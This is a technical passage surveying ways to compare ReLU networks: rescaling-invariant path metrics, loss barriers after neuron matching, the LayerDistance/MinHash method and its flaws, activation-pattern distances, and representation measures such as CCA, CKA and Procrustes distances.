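One solution is to fix the scale before comparing. The unit-length rule from the first section turns the two one-neuron networks into (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are 1 apart. Berner and colleagues instead *balance* each neuron by making its largest incoming and largest outgoing weights equal in size. That gives (1, 1) and (√2, √2), which are about 0.59 apart.

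The choice of rule can change how pairs of networks rank by similarity. Networks with products 100 and 101 differ by ReLU(x), just like those with products 1 and 2. Under the unit-length rule, both pairs are 1 apart, but with balanced weights, the networks with products 100 and 101 are 0.07 apart.

### Multiplying the weights along each path

We can avoid choosing a scale by comparing quantities that rescaling doesn't change. For a single neuron, the product uv doesn't change. Stock and Gribonval extend this to deep ReLU networks by multiplying the weights along every path from an input to an output through one neuron in each hidden layer. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides the next by c, so the path's product stays the same.

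Additional paths that start at hidden neurons account for the biases. The product for each of these paths is the starting neuron's bias times the weights from there to an output. Each output bias counts as a path by itself. The *path embedding* Φ(θ) of a network with weights θ is the list of all these products.

In the worked example from the first section, the first network computes 3·ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂). Its only non-zero path products are 3, from x₁ to the first output, and 2, from x₂ to the second. The version with the 100-fold scaling has the same products.

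Each output of a network is a sum over the paths p that lead to it:

$$f(x) = \sum_p a_p(x)\,x_p\,\Phi_p(\theta)$$

Here x_p is the input where the path starts, or 1 if the path starts with a bias. The factor a_p(x) is 1 if every hidden neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. So the output changes linearly with the path products as long as no neuron switches on or off.

Stock and Gribonval prove that if two networks have the same path products and every connection weight has the same sign in both, one is a rescaled version of the other. The theorem assumes that every hidden neuron in one of the networks has at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight. The sign condition is necessary because the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have product 1, but the first pair gives ReLU(x) and the second gives −ReLU(−x).

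Path products depend on the order of the neurons, so we still have to match the neurons. With one hidden layer, each path passes through at most one hidden neuron, so the Hungarian algorithm can find the matching that minimizes the total difference between path products.

### A bound from path products

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, define the *path metric* as the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' path products. They prove that it limits how far the outputs can differ on any input:

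$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\rVert_1 \le \max(\lVert x\rVert_\infty, 1)\,\lVert \Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\rVert_1$$

The left side adds up the differences over all outputs, and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the input. If the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1, the outputs can't differ by more than the path metric. Like the bounds in the previous section, this one holds for every input, but it doesn't require splitting the input region. It covers networks with shortcuts and pooling, but not attention, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

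The bound requires that no weight is positive in one network and negative in the other. Without this condition, ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) would be a counterexample, because the path metric between them is zero even though they are different functions. Pruning and rounding satisfy the condition, and so does a small enough training step if no weight is zero. Two networks trained from different seeds are very unlikely to satisfy it, even after their neurons are matched.

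We can still get a bound for such a pair by using a third network, which is a copy of the first with every weight set to zero if its sign differs in the second. The condition allows zeros, so the theorem applies between the first network and the third, and between the third and the second. The sum of the two path metrics then bounds the difference between the original networks, although this bound may be very large if many signs differ.

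Listing all the paths is impractical. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has about a million paths, and adding a second hidden layer of 128 neurons raises that to about 128 million. But the sum of the absolute path products is easy to compute for a fully connected ReLU network. We replace every weight and bias with its absolute value, set every input to 1, and add up the outputs.

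The difference between two networks' sums is never larger than their path metric. Gonon and colleagues show that the two are equal if one network is a pruned copy of the other, or a copy with every weight rounded towards zero. They computed one such sum for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 12 million weights, in 15 milliseconds.

The bound can be very loose because it treats every path as active and ignores differences that cancel out. If each of the digit classifier's million path products changes by 0.001, the path metric is about 1,000, which is too large to be useful when scores lie between −10 and 10.

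Path products may be more useful for deciding which weights to remove. Gonon and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 by removing the weights that contributed least to the sum of absolute path products. After retraining, the network was as accurate as one pruned by the usual method of removing the smallest weights. When they randomly rescaled the neurons before pruning, their method still removed the same weights, but the usual method removed different ones, and the network it produced was much less accurate.

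### Close weights can still give different functions

Networks with close weights compute close functions on a bounded set of inputs, but how close the weights must be depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights. Suppose a network is a chain of ten weights, all equal to 2, with a ReLU neuron between consecutive weights. For the input 1, its output is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Raising every weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 52. If all the weights were 1, the same change would raise the output by only 0.10.

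For fully connected networks without biases, Gonon and colleagues give the bound

$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\rVert_1 \le \max(\lVert x\rVert_\infty, 1)\,L\,W^2 R^{L-1}\,\max_i |\theta_i - \theta'_i|,$$

where L is the number of layers of weights and W is the largest number of neurons in a layer. R is at least 1, and no neuron's incoming weights may add up to more than R in absolute value. For the chain, the bound is about 54, close to the actual change of 52. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor W² would make the bound 10,000 times larger, and it would usually be far too pessimistic.

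A given distance between weights therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in outputs. A distance of 0.01 could have little effect on the outputs of a shallow network with small weights but a large effect on those of a deep network with large weights.

### Close functions can have distant weights

*Inverse stability* is the property that networks with nearly the same function have nearly the same weights, if we choose suitably among weight settings that compute the same function. ReLU networks can lack this property, as shown by the earlier example of a function with small outputs but an abrupt change of slope.

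The theorem described earlier, about functions that approach zero while their weights grow, comes from *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. The proof uses the fact that a network's function can be no steeper than a constant times Mᴸ, where M is the largest weight and L is the number of layers. The functions' outputs shrink towards zero, but their steepest slopes grow without limit, so their weights must grow too.

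Comparing slopes as well as outputs rules out this construction, but Berner and colleagues found other ways for inverse stability to fail in networks with one hidden layer and no biases:

- *Unbalanced weights.* Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (5, 0) and an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. The function 0.001·ReLU(x₂) is almost the same, but its first incoming weight must be zero, so the weights differ by at least 5. Balancing solves this by setting all the idle neuron's weights to zero.
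- *Duplicate directions.* A network with two neurons can compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁). To compute 2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.001·ReLU(x₂) instead, one neuron has to turn by a right angle. Merging the duplicates and leaving the spare neuron at zero avoids this.
- *Opposite directions.* Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a pair of neurons with opposite incoming weights can produce a linear function. Several such pairs can cancel out completely, even if their weights are large.

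Their theorem, mentioned earlier, excludes all three cases, but its bound still allows weights to differ by up to 0.4 when the slopes differ by 0.01. To exclude opposite directions, they add two inputs fixed at 1 and −1 and require every hidden neuron to have positive weights on both. With one extra hidden neuron, the restricted networks can still compute every function the original architecture could.

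Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had yet to establish further results of this kind for deep ReLU networks. Requiring two networks to agree only on a finite sample constrains their weights even less. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) experimented with handwritten digits and found that the number of independent ways small weight changes can affect the outputs on the training images falls during training. As it falls, more directions in weight space leave those outputs unchanged.

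### The loss between two matched networks

Instead of measuring the distance between two networks, researchers often examine the networks on the straight line between them. They first match B to A, and then mix the weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\theta_B), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here π(θ_B) is the matched version of B, which still computes the same function as B. The *loss* 𝓛 is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends:

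$$\max_{\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_\lambda) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

This definition suits networks with about the same loss. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at A to 0.6 at B, the barrier is 0.2, even though the loss never rises above its value at B. Theus and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the straight line between the two end losses from the loss along the path, which gives a barrier of zero.

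Without matching neurons first, even equivalent networks can have a high barrier between them. In the worked example from the first section, the two networks have the same neurons in opposite orders. Both output (3, 0) for the input (1, 0), but the network halfway between them outputs (1.5, 0.5). Rescaling causes the same problem. Two one-neuron networks with weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both have a weight product of 1, but averaging their weights gives a network with a product of about 25.5.

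Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits and between wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not between narrower residual networks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

Matching by weights works much less well for transformers. Li and Shen compared independently trained image classifiers and language models from the Pythia family:

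| Loss barrier | No matching | Weight matching | Learned, one network | Learned, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Learned matching starts from the weight matching and then adjusts the symmetries by gradient descent to lower the loss along the line between the two networks' weights. The third column of results uses the method of Theus and colleagues, which transforms only one network. Li and Shen transform both networks and prove that this adds no freedom in principle, so the improvement must come from an easier search.

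If we measure the loss in natural-log units, as is usual for language models, a barrier of 0.23 means the typical probability given to the correct next token is about 20% lower than at the ends of the line. With a barrier of 4.75, it is more than 100 times lower. Even learned matching doesn't always keep the barrier low. It did for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, but the barrier was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size.

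### A low barrier does not prove equal function

The barrier is calculated from the networks' errors, so it can be zero even when their outputs are very different. Suppose the correct function is ReLU(x), and two one-neuron networks both have an incoming weight of 1. The first has an outgoing weight of 0, so it always outputs zero. The second has an outgoing weight of 2, so it always outputs twice the correct value. Their squared errors are equal, and the network halfway between them has no error, so the barrier is zero.

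Ainsworth and colleagues split the images in CIFAR-100 into two sets. One contained 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second contained the remaining images. They trained a network on each set, matched their neurons and mixed their weights. The mixed network had a lower loss on the combined data than either original.

The barrier isn't a metric either, because it can violate the triangle inequality. The region of low-loss weights can be curved, so the barriers from A to B and from B to C can both be zero while the straight line from A to C passes through weights with higher loss.

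A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks differ in function, because a better match might remove it. For the Pythia models with a billion weights, the barrier was 4.75 after weight matching and 0.23 after learned matching, even though neither method changed what the networks compute.

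## Comparing the regions where neurons are active

Rescaling a neuron changes its weights but not its *activation region*, the set of inputs on which it is active.

Kutomanov uses these regions to define LayerDistance, a distance between corresponding hidden layers of two ReLU networks with the same architecture. Each region belongs to a single neuron, but other researchers often use "activation region" to mean a set of inputs on which every neuron in the network keeps the same on/off state, as in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019).

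### From regions to a distance between layers

In the first hidden layer, a neuron's activation region is the set of inputs on one side of its boundary. The region does not depend on the neuron's outgoing weights.

Kutomanov compares two regions within a bounded box, using the share of their combined volume that lies in only one of them. Exact volumes are impractical to compute when there are many inputs, so the method counts sample points instead:

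1. Rescale each neuron's incoming weights to length one. In the first hidden layer this has no effect on the result, because it doesn't change when a neuron is active.
2. Choose N sample points x₁, …, x_N and record which of them activate each neuron j:

$$S_j = \{\, i : w_j \cdot x_i + b_j > 0 \,\}$$

3. Drop every neuron that is active on none of the points or on all of them. If several neurons in a layer have the same set, keep only one.
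4. For each neuron u in one layer and v in the other, compute the *Jaccard distance*:

$$d_J(u, v) = 1 - \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|}$$

5. Match the neurons with the Hungarian algorithm, so that the total distance is as small as possible, and average over the M matched pairs:

$$\text{LayerDistance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d_J(u_i, v_i)$$

M is the number of neurons left in the smaller layer. Any unmatched neurons in the other layer don't count.

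For example, take two single-input networks and the sample points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Network A has the hidden neurons A1 = ReLU(x + 0.5) and A2 = ReLU(−x + 0.5). Network B has B1 = ReLU(−x − 0.5) and B2 = ReLU(x − 0.5).

| Neuron | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | off | off | on | on | on |
| A2 | on | on | on | off | off |
| B1 | on | on | off | off | off |
| B2 | off | off | off | on | on |

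A1 and B2 are active together on two points, and at least one of them is active on three, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The distance between A2 and B1 is also 1/3. The other two pairs share no active points, so their distances are 1. The best matching is therefore A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which gives a LayerDistance of 1/3.

The Jaccard distance ignores points where both neurons are off, which makes it sensitive to differences between neurons that are rarely active. If one neuron is active on 1% of the points and a second is active on those points and a further 1%, their distance is 0.5. If the first is instead active on 98% of the points, and the second again on those and a further 1%, their distance is only about 0.01.

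### Compressing the records with MinHash

Kutomanov calculates that a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons needs about two million sample points to estimate how often each neuron is active to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence for all the neurons at once. Comparing every neuron in one such layer with every neuron in another would take about 8 trillion elementary steps.

This sample size is much larger than the stated guarantee requires, because the calculation uses Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which allows for neurons that depend on the sample. If we draw the points at random after training, the neurons are already fixed, and a simpler result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the same guarantee with ln(2 × 2,048/0.01)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2,600 points. A larger sample may still be worthwhile, since an error of 5 percentage points is too big for comparing neurons that are active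 on only 2% of inputs.

To shorten the records, Kutomanov uses *MinHash*, a standard method for comparing large sets. It puts the sample points in a random order and records, for each neuron, the first point that activates it. The probability that two neurons have the same first point equals their Jaccard index, |S_u ∩ S_v| / |S_u ∪ S_v|. This is because each point in the union is equally likely to come first, and the neurons have the same first point exactly when that point activates both. In the example, A1 and B2 have the same first point unless 0 comes before both 1 and 2, so the probability is 2/3.

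Repeating this with K random orders gives an estimate of the Jaccard distance:

$$\rho(u, v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[h_t(S_u) \neq h_t(S_v)]$$

Here h_t(S) is the position of the first active point in order t. In practice, a hash function replaces each order by assigning each point a number that looks random. The K values for a neuron form its *sketch*.

With 512 hash functions, each pair of neurons takes 512 comparisons instead of two million. But making the sketches takes about a trillion operations per layer if neurons are active on half the points, because every active point has to go through every hash function. MinHash therefore helps mainly when we want to compare each layer with many others.

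### Which guarantees hold

The exact Jaccard distance is a metric on sets of sample points. It is only a pseudometric on neurons, since two neurons with slightly different boundaries have a distance of zero if no sample point lies between the boundaries.

The MinHash estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of √(d(1 − d)/K) for a true distance d and K hash functions. With 512 hash functions, this is about 0.022 when d is 0.5. Two different sets have the same sketch with probability Jᴷ, where J is their Jaccard index. For 512 hash functions, that probability is 0.6% if J is 0.99 but 60% if J is 0.999. So an estimated distance of zero shows that two sets are probably equal only if any difference between them would be large enough to detect.

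Kutomanov writes that random errors can also break the triangle inequality, but they can't if all neurons use the same hash functions, which they must for their sketches to be comparable. The estimate is then the share of positions where two sketches differ, so it obeys the triangle inequality for the same reason disagreement does.

Kutomanov also proves a bound on how reliably MinHash puts two distances in the right order. If the true distances differ by δ, the estimates have the right order with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−Kδ²/2). For a probability of at least 1 − α, it is enough that

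$$K \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\delta^2}.$$

With 512 hash functions and 95% reliability, δ must be at least 0.12. Reducing it to 0.05 takes nearly 3,000 hash functions. This bound is conservative. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a normal approximation suggests that 512 hash functions are enough to order distances that differ by about 0.05.

LayerDistance itself is still not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose neurons a and c are never active on the same point, and three layers contain the neurons (a, a), (a, c) and (c, c). After we drop duplicates, the first layer has only a and the third has only c. These two layers are each at distance 0 from the middle layer, but at distance 1 from each other. The triangle inequality would hold if we kept all neurons and the layers had equal width.

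Dropping neurons can also make the score jump. Suppose two layers have two neurons each, one that is never active and one whose activation region is the same in both layers. Their LayerDistance is zero. Now suppose a tiny change to the biases makes each inactive neuron active on one sample point, and the point is different in each layer. The distance between these two neurons is 1, so the average rises to 0.5, even though the networks' functions may have barely changed.

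### The ellipse experiment

Kutomanov tested LayerDistance on one pair of networks that decide whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Each network had two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The 16,000 sample points covered a square from −10 to 10 in both directions. Kutomanov trained the networks on 80% of the points, tested them on the rest, and used all 16,000 to record when neurons were active.

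After 20 passes through the training data, both networks had a test accuracy of about 99%. A network that always output "outside" would already be right about 91% of the time, because the ellipse covers only 9.4% of the square.

Plots showed that neurons with the same number had boundaries in different places in the two networks. Kutomanov reports a LayerDistance of 0.1696 with 512 hash functions and 0.1560 with exact Jaccard distances, and interprets these values as relatively high functional similarity.

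These averages don't agree with the paper's own tables, which list all 32 matched pairs for both methods:

| | Reported | Recomputed from the listed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash, 512 hash functions | 0.1696 | 0.1802 |
| Exact Jaccard distance | 0.1560 | 0.1829 |

Kutomanov doesn't explain the discrepancy. The averages and the tables may come from different runs. The recomputed averages differ by only 0.003, while the reported ones differ by 0.014, so MinHash may have been more accurate than it appears from the reported averages. Kutomanov reports a mean absolute error of 0.0136 for MinHash over all 1,024 possible pairs of neurons.

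The two methods also chose the same partner for 28 of the 32 neurons. The other four were two pairs that swapped partners. One pair was neurons 19 and 28 of the first network, neither of which had a good match in the second. With exact distances, each was about 0.82 from its partner, and together they made up 28% of the total distance. The median distance was only about 0.10, so most neurons in the layer have a close match and a few have none, which the average does not show.

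### What unrelated layers would score

The experiment included no unrelated or untrained layers for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 0.18 is low. A rough calculation suggests that it may not be. Before training, biases are usually zero, so every neuron's boundary passes through the centre of the square. If the weight vectors of two neurons are t degrees apart, their Jaccard distance on a disc around the centre is

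$$d_J = \frac{2t}{180 + t}.$$

With 32 random directions in each layer, the best matching would leave an average gap of roughly 20 degrees, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. The value for a square should be similar. Two untrained layers might score almost the same as the trained ones because 32 lines through a plane cover most directions.

This baseline also depends on the number of inputs. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the formula gives 0.67 at 90 degrees. A score of 0.4 would therefore be well below chance with hundreds of inputs but well above chance with two.

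*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons across models by the correlation between their activations, and used two checks for matches that arise by chance. The first check repeated the matching on untrained networks. The second repeated it on trained networks after shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same inputs, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. Applying both checks to LayerDistance would take little extra work.

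### What LayerDistance can miss

Kutomanov calls LayerDistance a measure of functional similarity, but it ignores how the network uses its hidden neurons. For example, two networks that both have the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have a LayerDistance of zero because their hidden layers are identical. Suppose the first network adds the outputs of these neurons and subtracts 1, so its output is |x| − 1. The second has the opposite output weights and bias, so its output is 1 − |x|. If a positive output means "yes", the two networks give opposite answers everywhere except at x = ±1, where both outputs are zero.

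The opposite can happen too. Both of these networks compute f(x) = x:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) - 1$$

For inputs between −2 and 2, the Jaccard distances of the matched neurons are 1/3 and 1/2, so LayerDistance is about 0.42 even though the two functions are identical. LayerDistance measures whether two layers divide up their inputs in a similar way.

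The result also depends on the box the sample points come from. The neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) differ in whether they are active only when x is between 0 and 1. Their Jaccard distance is 0.5 if the points evenly cover the range from −2 to 2, 0.1 for −10 to 10, and 0.01 for −100 to 100. If all the points lie between 2 and 10, both neurons are always active and the method drops them. Kutomanov acknowledges that a poor sample can hide differences or exaggerate similarity.

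In deeper layers, the distance also depends on the arbitrary order of the previous layer's neurons, because Kutomanov draws the sample points in each layer's own input space. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are its first and second inputs, the outputs of the two first-layer neurons. In a copy of the network with the first-layer neurons swapped, the same neuron computes ReLU(h₂ − h₁). The two versions are never active at the same point (h₁, h₂), so their distance is 1 even though the networks are equivalent. The final matching can't correct this, because it reorders the neurons being compared but not their inputs.

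A simple solution is to choose points in the input space of the whole network, run both networks on them, and record when each deeper neuron is active. Reordering or rescaling earlier layers then has no effect. The experiment could not reveal the problem because its networks had only one hidden layer.

### Other measures based on activation patterns

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler measure, the *ReLU activation pattern distance*. It is the fraction of neuron-input pairs for which the neuron is active in one network and inactive in the other. Unlike the Jaccard distance, it counts a neuron that is inactive in both networks as agreement, so a neuron that becomes active on one more input changes the distance only slightly.

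The ReLU activation pattern distance compares neurons by position, without matching them. In the five-point example, A1 and B1 differ on every point, and so do A2 and B2, so the distance is 1. If we listed B's neurons in the opposite order, the distance would be 0.2.

Fort and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing networks with a common origin. They partly trained a parent network, copied it, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. Since the copies started with the same weights, neurons in the same position probably still corresponded. For residual networks that classify small photographs, copies that separated later ended up with more similar activation patterns and predictions.

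*Copy, Right?* (2021) applies a similar measure to stolen models. Its testing framework, DeepJudge, calculates how often only one of the two neurons in the same position has an output above a set threshold, and averages this over a layer. It also creates test inputs that push individual neurons above the highest output they reached on the training data. A thief could defeat the activation measure by reordering the neurons, unless the investigator matched them first.

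Unlike LayerDistance, DeepJudge includes a baseline from models known not to be copies, which were trained separately on different data or from different starting weights. It measures their distances from the original model and calculates a lower limit with 99% confidence. For measures that use hidden neurons, a suspect model's distance must be below 60% of that limit to count as evidence of copying. DeepJudge then combines several measures by majority vote.

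*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies which combinations of neurons can be on together in networks without biases. It calls two networks *pattern-equivalent* if some reordering of the hidden neurons within each layer makes their sets of possible combinations the same. This test gives only a yes-or-no answer and ignores the size of each region.

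One of their examples has two inputs and three hidden neurons. The two networks can have any output weights, and otherwise differ only in the first neuron's incoming weights, which are (0, 1) in one and (0, −1) in the other. Each network allows six combinations of active neurons, and swapping the second and third neurons turns one set of combinations into the other, so the networks are pattern-equivalent. But their LayerDistance on a square centred on zero is 1/3, because the second and third neurons match exactly while the first is active on opposite halves of the square.

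Finkel and colleagues also prove that, for networks of any depth and almost all weight settings, a small enough change to the weights leaves the set of combinations unchanged. Pattern equivalence therefore can't be used to measure changes that small.

LayerDistance records which inputs activate each neuron and ignores the output weights. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps all the weights of both networks, but for each neuron it stores only μ, the share of training inputs on which that neuron is active in the first network. It aims to estimate how far apart the two networks' outputs are on the training data without storing that data.

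They replace each ReLU with a random switch that is on with probability μ, and use the same switch in both networks. The difference between the networks then passes from layer to layer:

$$\Delta s = \Delta W\,a_0 + W_1\,\Delta a + \Delta b, \qquad \Delta a' = m \odot \Delta s$$

Here ΔW and Δb are the differences in weights and biases, a₀ is the layer's input in the first network, Δa is the difference between the two networks' inputs to the layer, and W₁ holds the second network's weights. The vector m contains the switches, which multiply Δs neuron by neuron to give the difference Δa′ in the layer's outputs. Differential verification breaks down the difference in the same way, but calculates a guaranteed range instead of an average. Besides μ and the weights, the method needs only the mean and covariance of the training inputs. If it stores only the variance of each input instead of the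 full covariance, these statistics take no more space than two training examples.

This method would detect the reversed output weights in the earlier example, since they appear directly in ΔW. But it applies the first network's switches to the second, so it misses the effect of neurons that are active on different inputs in the two networks. It also treats the switches as independent and compares neurons by position. It is therefore better suited to comparing a network before and after further training than to comparing two networks trained from different seeds.

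| Measure | Information it uses | Matches neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| LayerDistance | Which sample points activate each neuron | Yes |
| ReLU activation pattern distance | Whether each neuron is on or off for each input | No |
| DeepJudge's layer activation distance | Whether each neuron's output exceeds a threshold | No |
| Pattern equivalence | Which neurons can be on together | Yes, allows any reordering within layers |
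| Random-switch approximation | All weights, how often each neuron is active, mean and covariance of the inputs | No |

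## Comparing hidden activations

Two networks can produce similar outputs through different intermediate steps. Researchers compare those steps by running both networks on the same probe set and recording the activations of one hidden layer in each. The *representation* of a layer with D neurons on N inputs is the N × D matrix R of its activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. LayerDistance reduces each entry to on or off, but the measures below use the full values.

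### Which changes should not count

Subtracting one matrix from the other fails for the same reason as subtracting weights: the order of the neurons is arbitrary. A measure has to ignore some changes to the matrix, and we have to choose them first because they determine what a perfect score means. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues list the usual choices:

- *Reordering* swaps columns.
- *Orthogonal transformations* rotate or reflect the activations, R → RQ with QᵀQ = I. They mix the neurons but preserve every distance between two inputs.
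- *Isotropic scaling* multiplies the whole matrix by one positive number.
- *Invertible linear transformations*, R → RA, can also stretch some directions more than others.
- *Translations* add a constant to each neuron. Most measures remove them by *centring*, which means subtracting each column's mean.

Raghu and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo the transformation by multiplying its own weights by the inverse. Kornblith and colleagues objected in 2019 that such transformations affect training. They added that a measure ignoring them can't distinguish between full-rank representations when a layer has more neurons than there are input examples. They preferred to ignore only orthogonal transformations and scaling.

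Neither choice matches the symmetries of a ReLU network, which include rescaling a single neuron but not rotating a whole layer.

### Four measures

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. With centred matrices R and R′, the i-th canonical correlation and the usual score are

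$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,w'_i} \mathrm{corr}(R w_i,\, R' w'_i), \qquad \text{mean CCA} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i.$$

Any invertible linear transformation leaves this score unchanged, because the weights w can absorb it.

The two *Procrustes distances* move one matrix as close as possible to the other and measure the remaining gap:

$$d_{\text{perm}} = \min_{\Pi}\lVert R\Pi - R'\rVert_F, \qquad d_{\text{orth}} = \min_{Q}\lVert RQ - R'\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert R\rVert_F^2 + \lVert R'\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert R^\top R'\rVert_*}$$

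Here Π runs over reorderings and Q over orthogonal matrices. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best reordering, and a standard matrix decomposition gives the best Q.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids matching neurons altogether. In its linear form, it first computes K = RRᵀ, an N × N table of how similar each pair of inputs looks to the layer, measured by the dot product of their activations. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables:

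$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert K'\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^\top R'\rVert_F}$$

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, also compares tables of pairwise similarities, usually by rank correlation.

### One matrix, different verdicts

Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, and on four inputs the first outputs 2, 2, 0, 0 and the second 2, 0, 2, 0. Centring subtracts 1 from every entry:

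$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Let a and b be the columns, and let c = (1, −1, −1, 1) be the centred activations of a third neuron, which is uncorrelated with both.

| First layer | Second layer | Mean CCA | CKA | Orthogonal Procrustes | Permutation Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | b, a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | a, b rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.16 |
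| a, b | 2a, 2b | 1 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 10a, b | a, 10b | 1 | 0.02 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 10a, b | 10a, c | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The first three rows follow from the permitted transformations. The last two are more worrying. The layers (10a, b) and (a, 10b) can belong to equivalent networks, since each is a rescaling of the same two neurons, but their CKA is close to zero.

Suppose both networks in the last row answer "yes" exactly when their second neuron is on. They disagree on two of the four inputs, but CKA is almost 1 because the first neuron's large activations dominate the pairwise similarities. Both Procrustes distances are also much smaller for this pair than for the equivalent pair.

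CCA ranks these two pairs correctly, but only because the weak second neuron matters here. If b and c were just noise, and a thousand times smaller, mean CCA would still be 0.5. One variant, SVCCA, first drops the weakest directions, usually keeping 99% of the variance. In the last row, the first neuron has 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA would discard the second neuron, which determines the answer, and return 1. Another variant, PWCCA, weights each correlation by how much it contributes to the first network's activations.

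*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that when the CKA between two layers is near 1, their orthogonal Procrustes distance after the best rescaling is small, and a linear map can predict one layer from the other. It also shows that CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear map predicts one layer perfectly from the other.

### Which measures are metrics

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, proved that both Procrustes distances are metrics if we treat representations related by a permitted transformation as the same. The proof requires each permitted transformation to have a permitted inverse, which makes the distance symmetric, and to preserve distances, which gives the triangle inequality. If one transformation brings A within d(A, B) of B and another brings B within d(B, C) of C, applying both to A brings it within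 d(A, B) + d(B, C) of C. Invertible linear transformations don't always preserve distances because they can shrink them.

Scores based on CCA, CKA and RSA are symmetric but violate the triangle inequality. For example, suppose three layers have one neuron each, with activations a, a + b and b, where a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The canonical correlation is 0.71 between the first and second layers, 0.71 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third. If we use one minus the correlation as a distance, the first two distances add up to 0.59, which is less than the distance of 1 between the first and third layers.

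Williams and colleagues fix mean CCA by taking its arccosine, which turns the correlation into an angle. The three distances become 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Taking the arccosine also fixes linear CKA, which is already the cosine of an angle.

| Measure | Ignores reordering | Ignores rotation | Ignores scaling of the whole layer | Ignores all invertible linear maps | Metric? |
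|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its arccosine |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only its arccosine |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Permutation Procrustes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Another common method is to predict one layer's activations from the other's by linear regression, but the result depends on which layer is predicted. If one layer has neurons a and b and the other has only a, the first layer predicts the second perfectly, but predicting the first from the second misses b.

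### How many inputs the measures need

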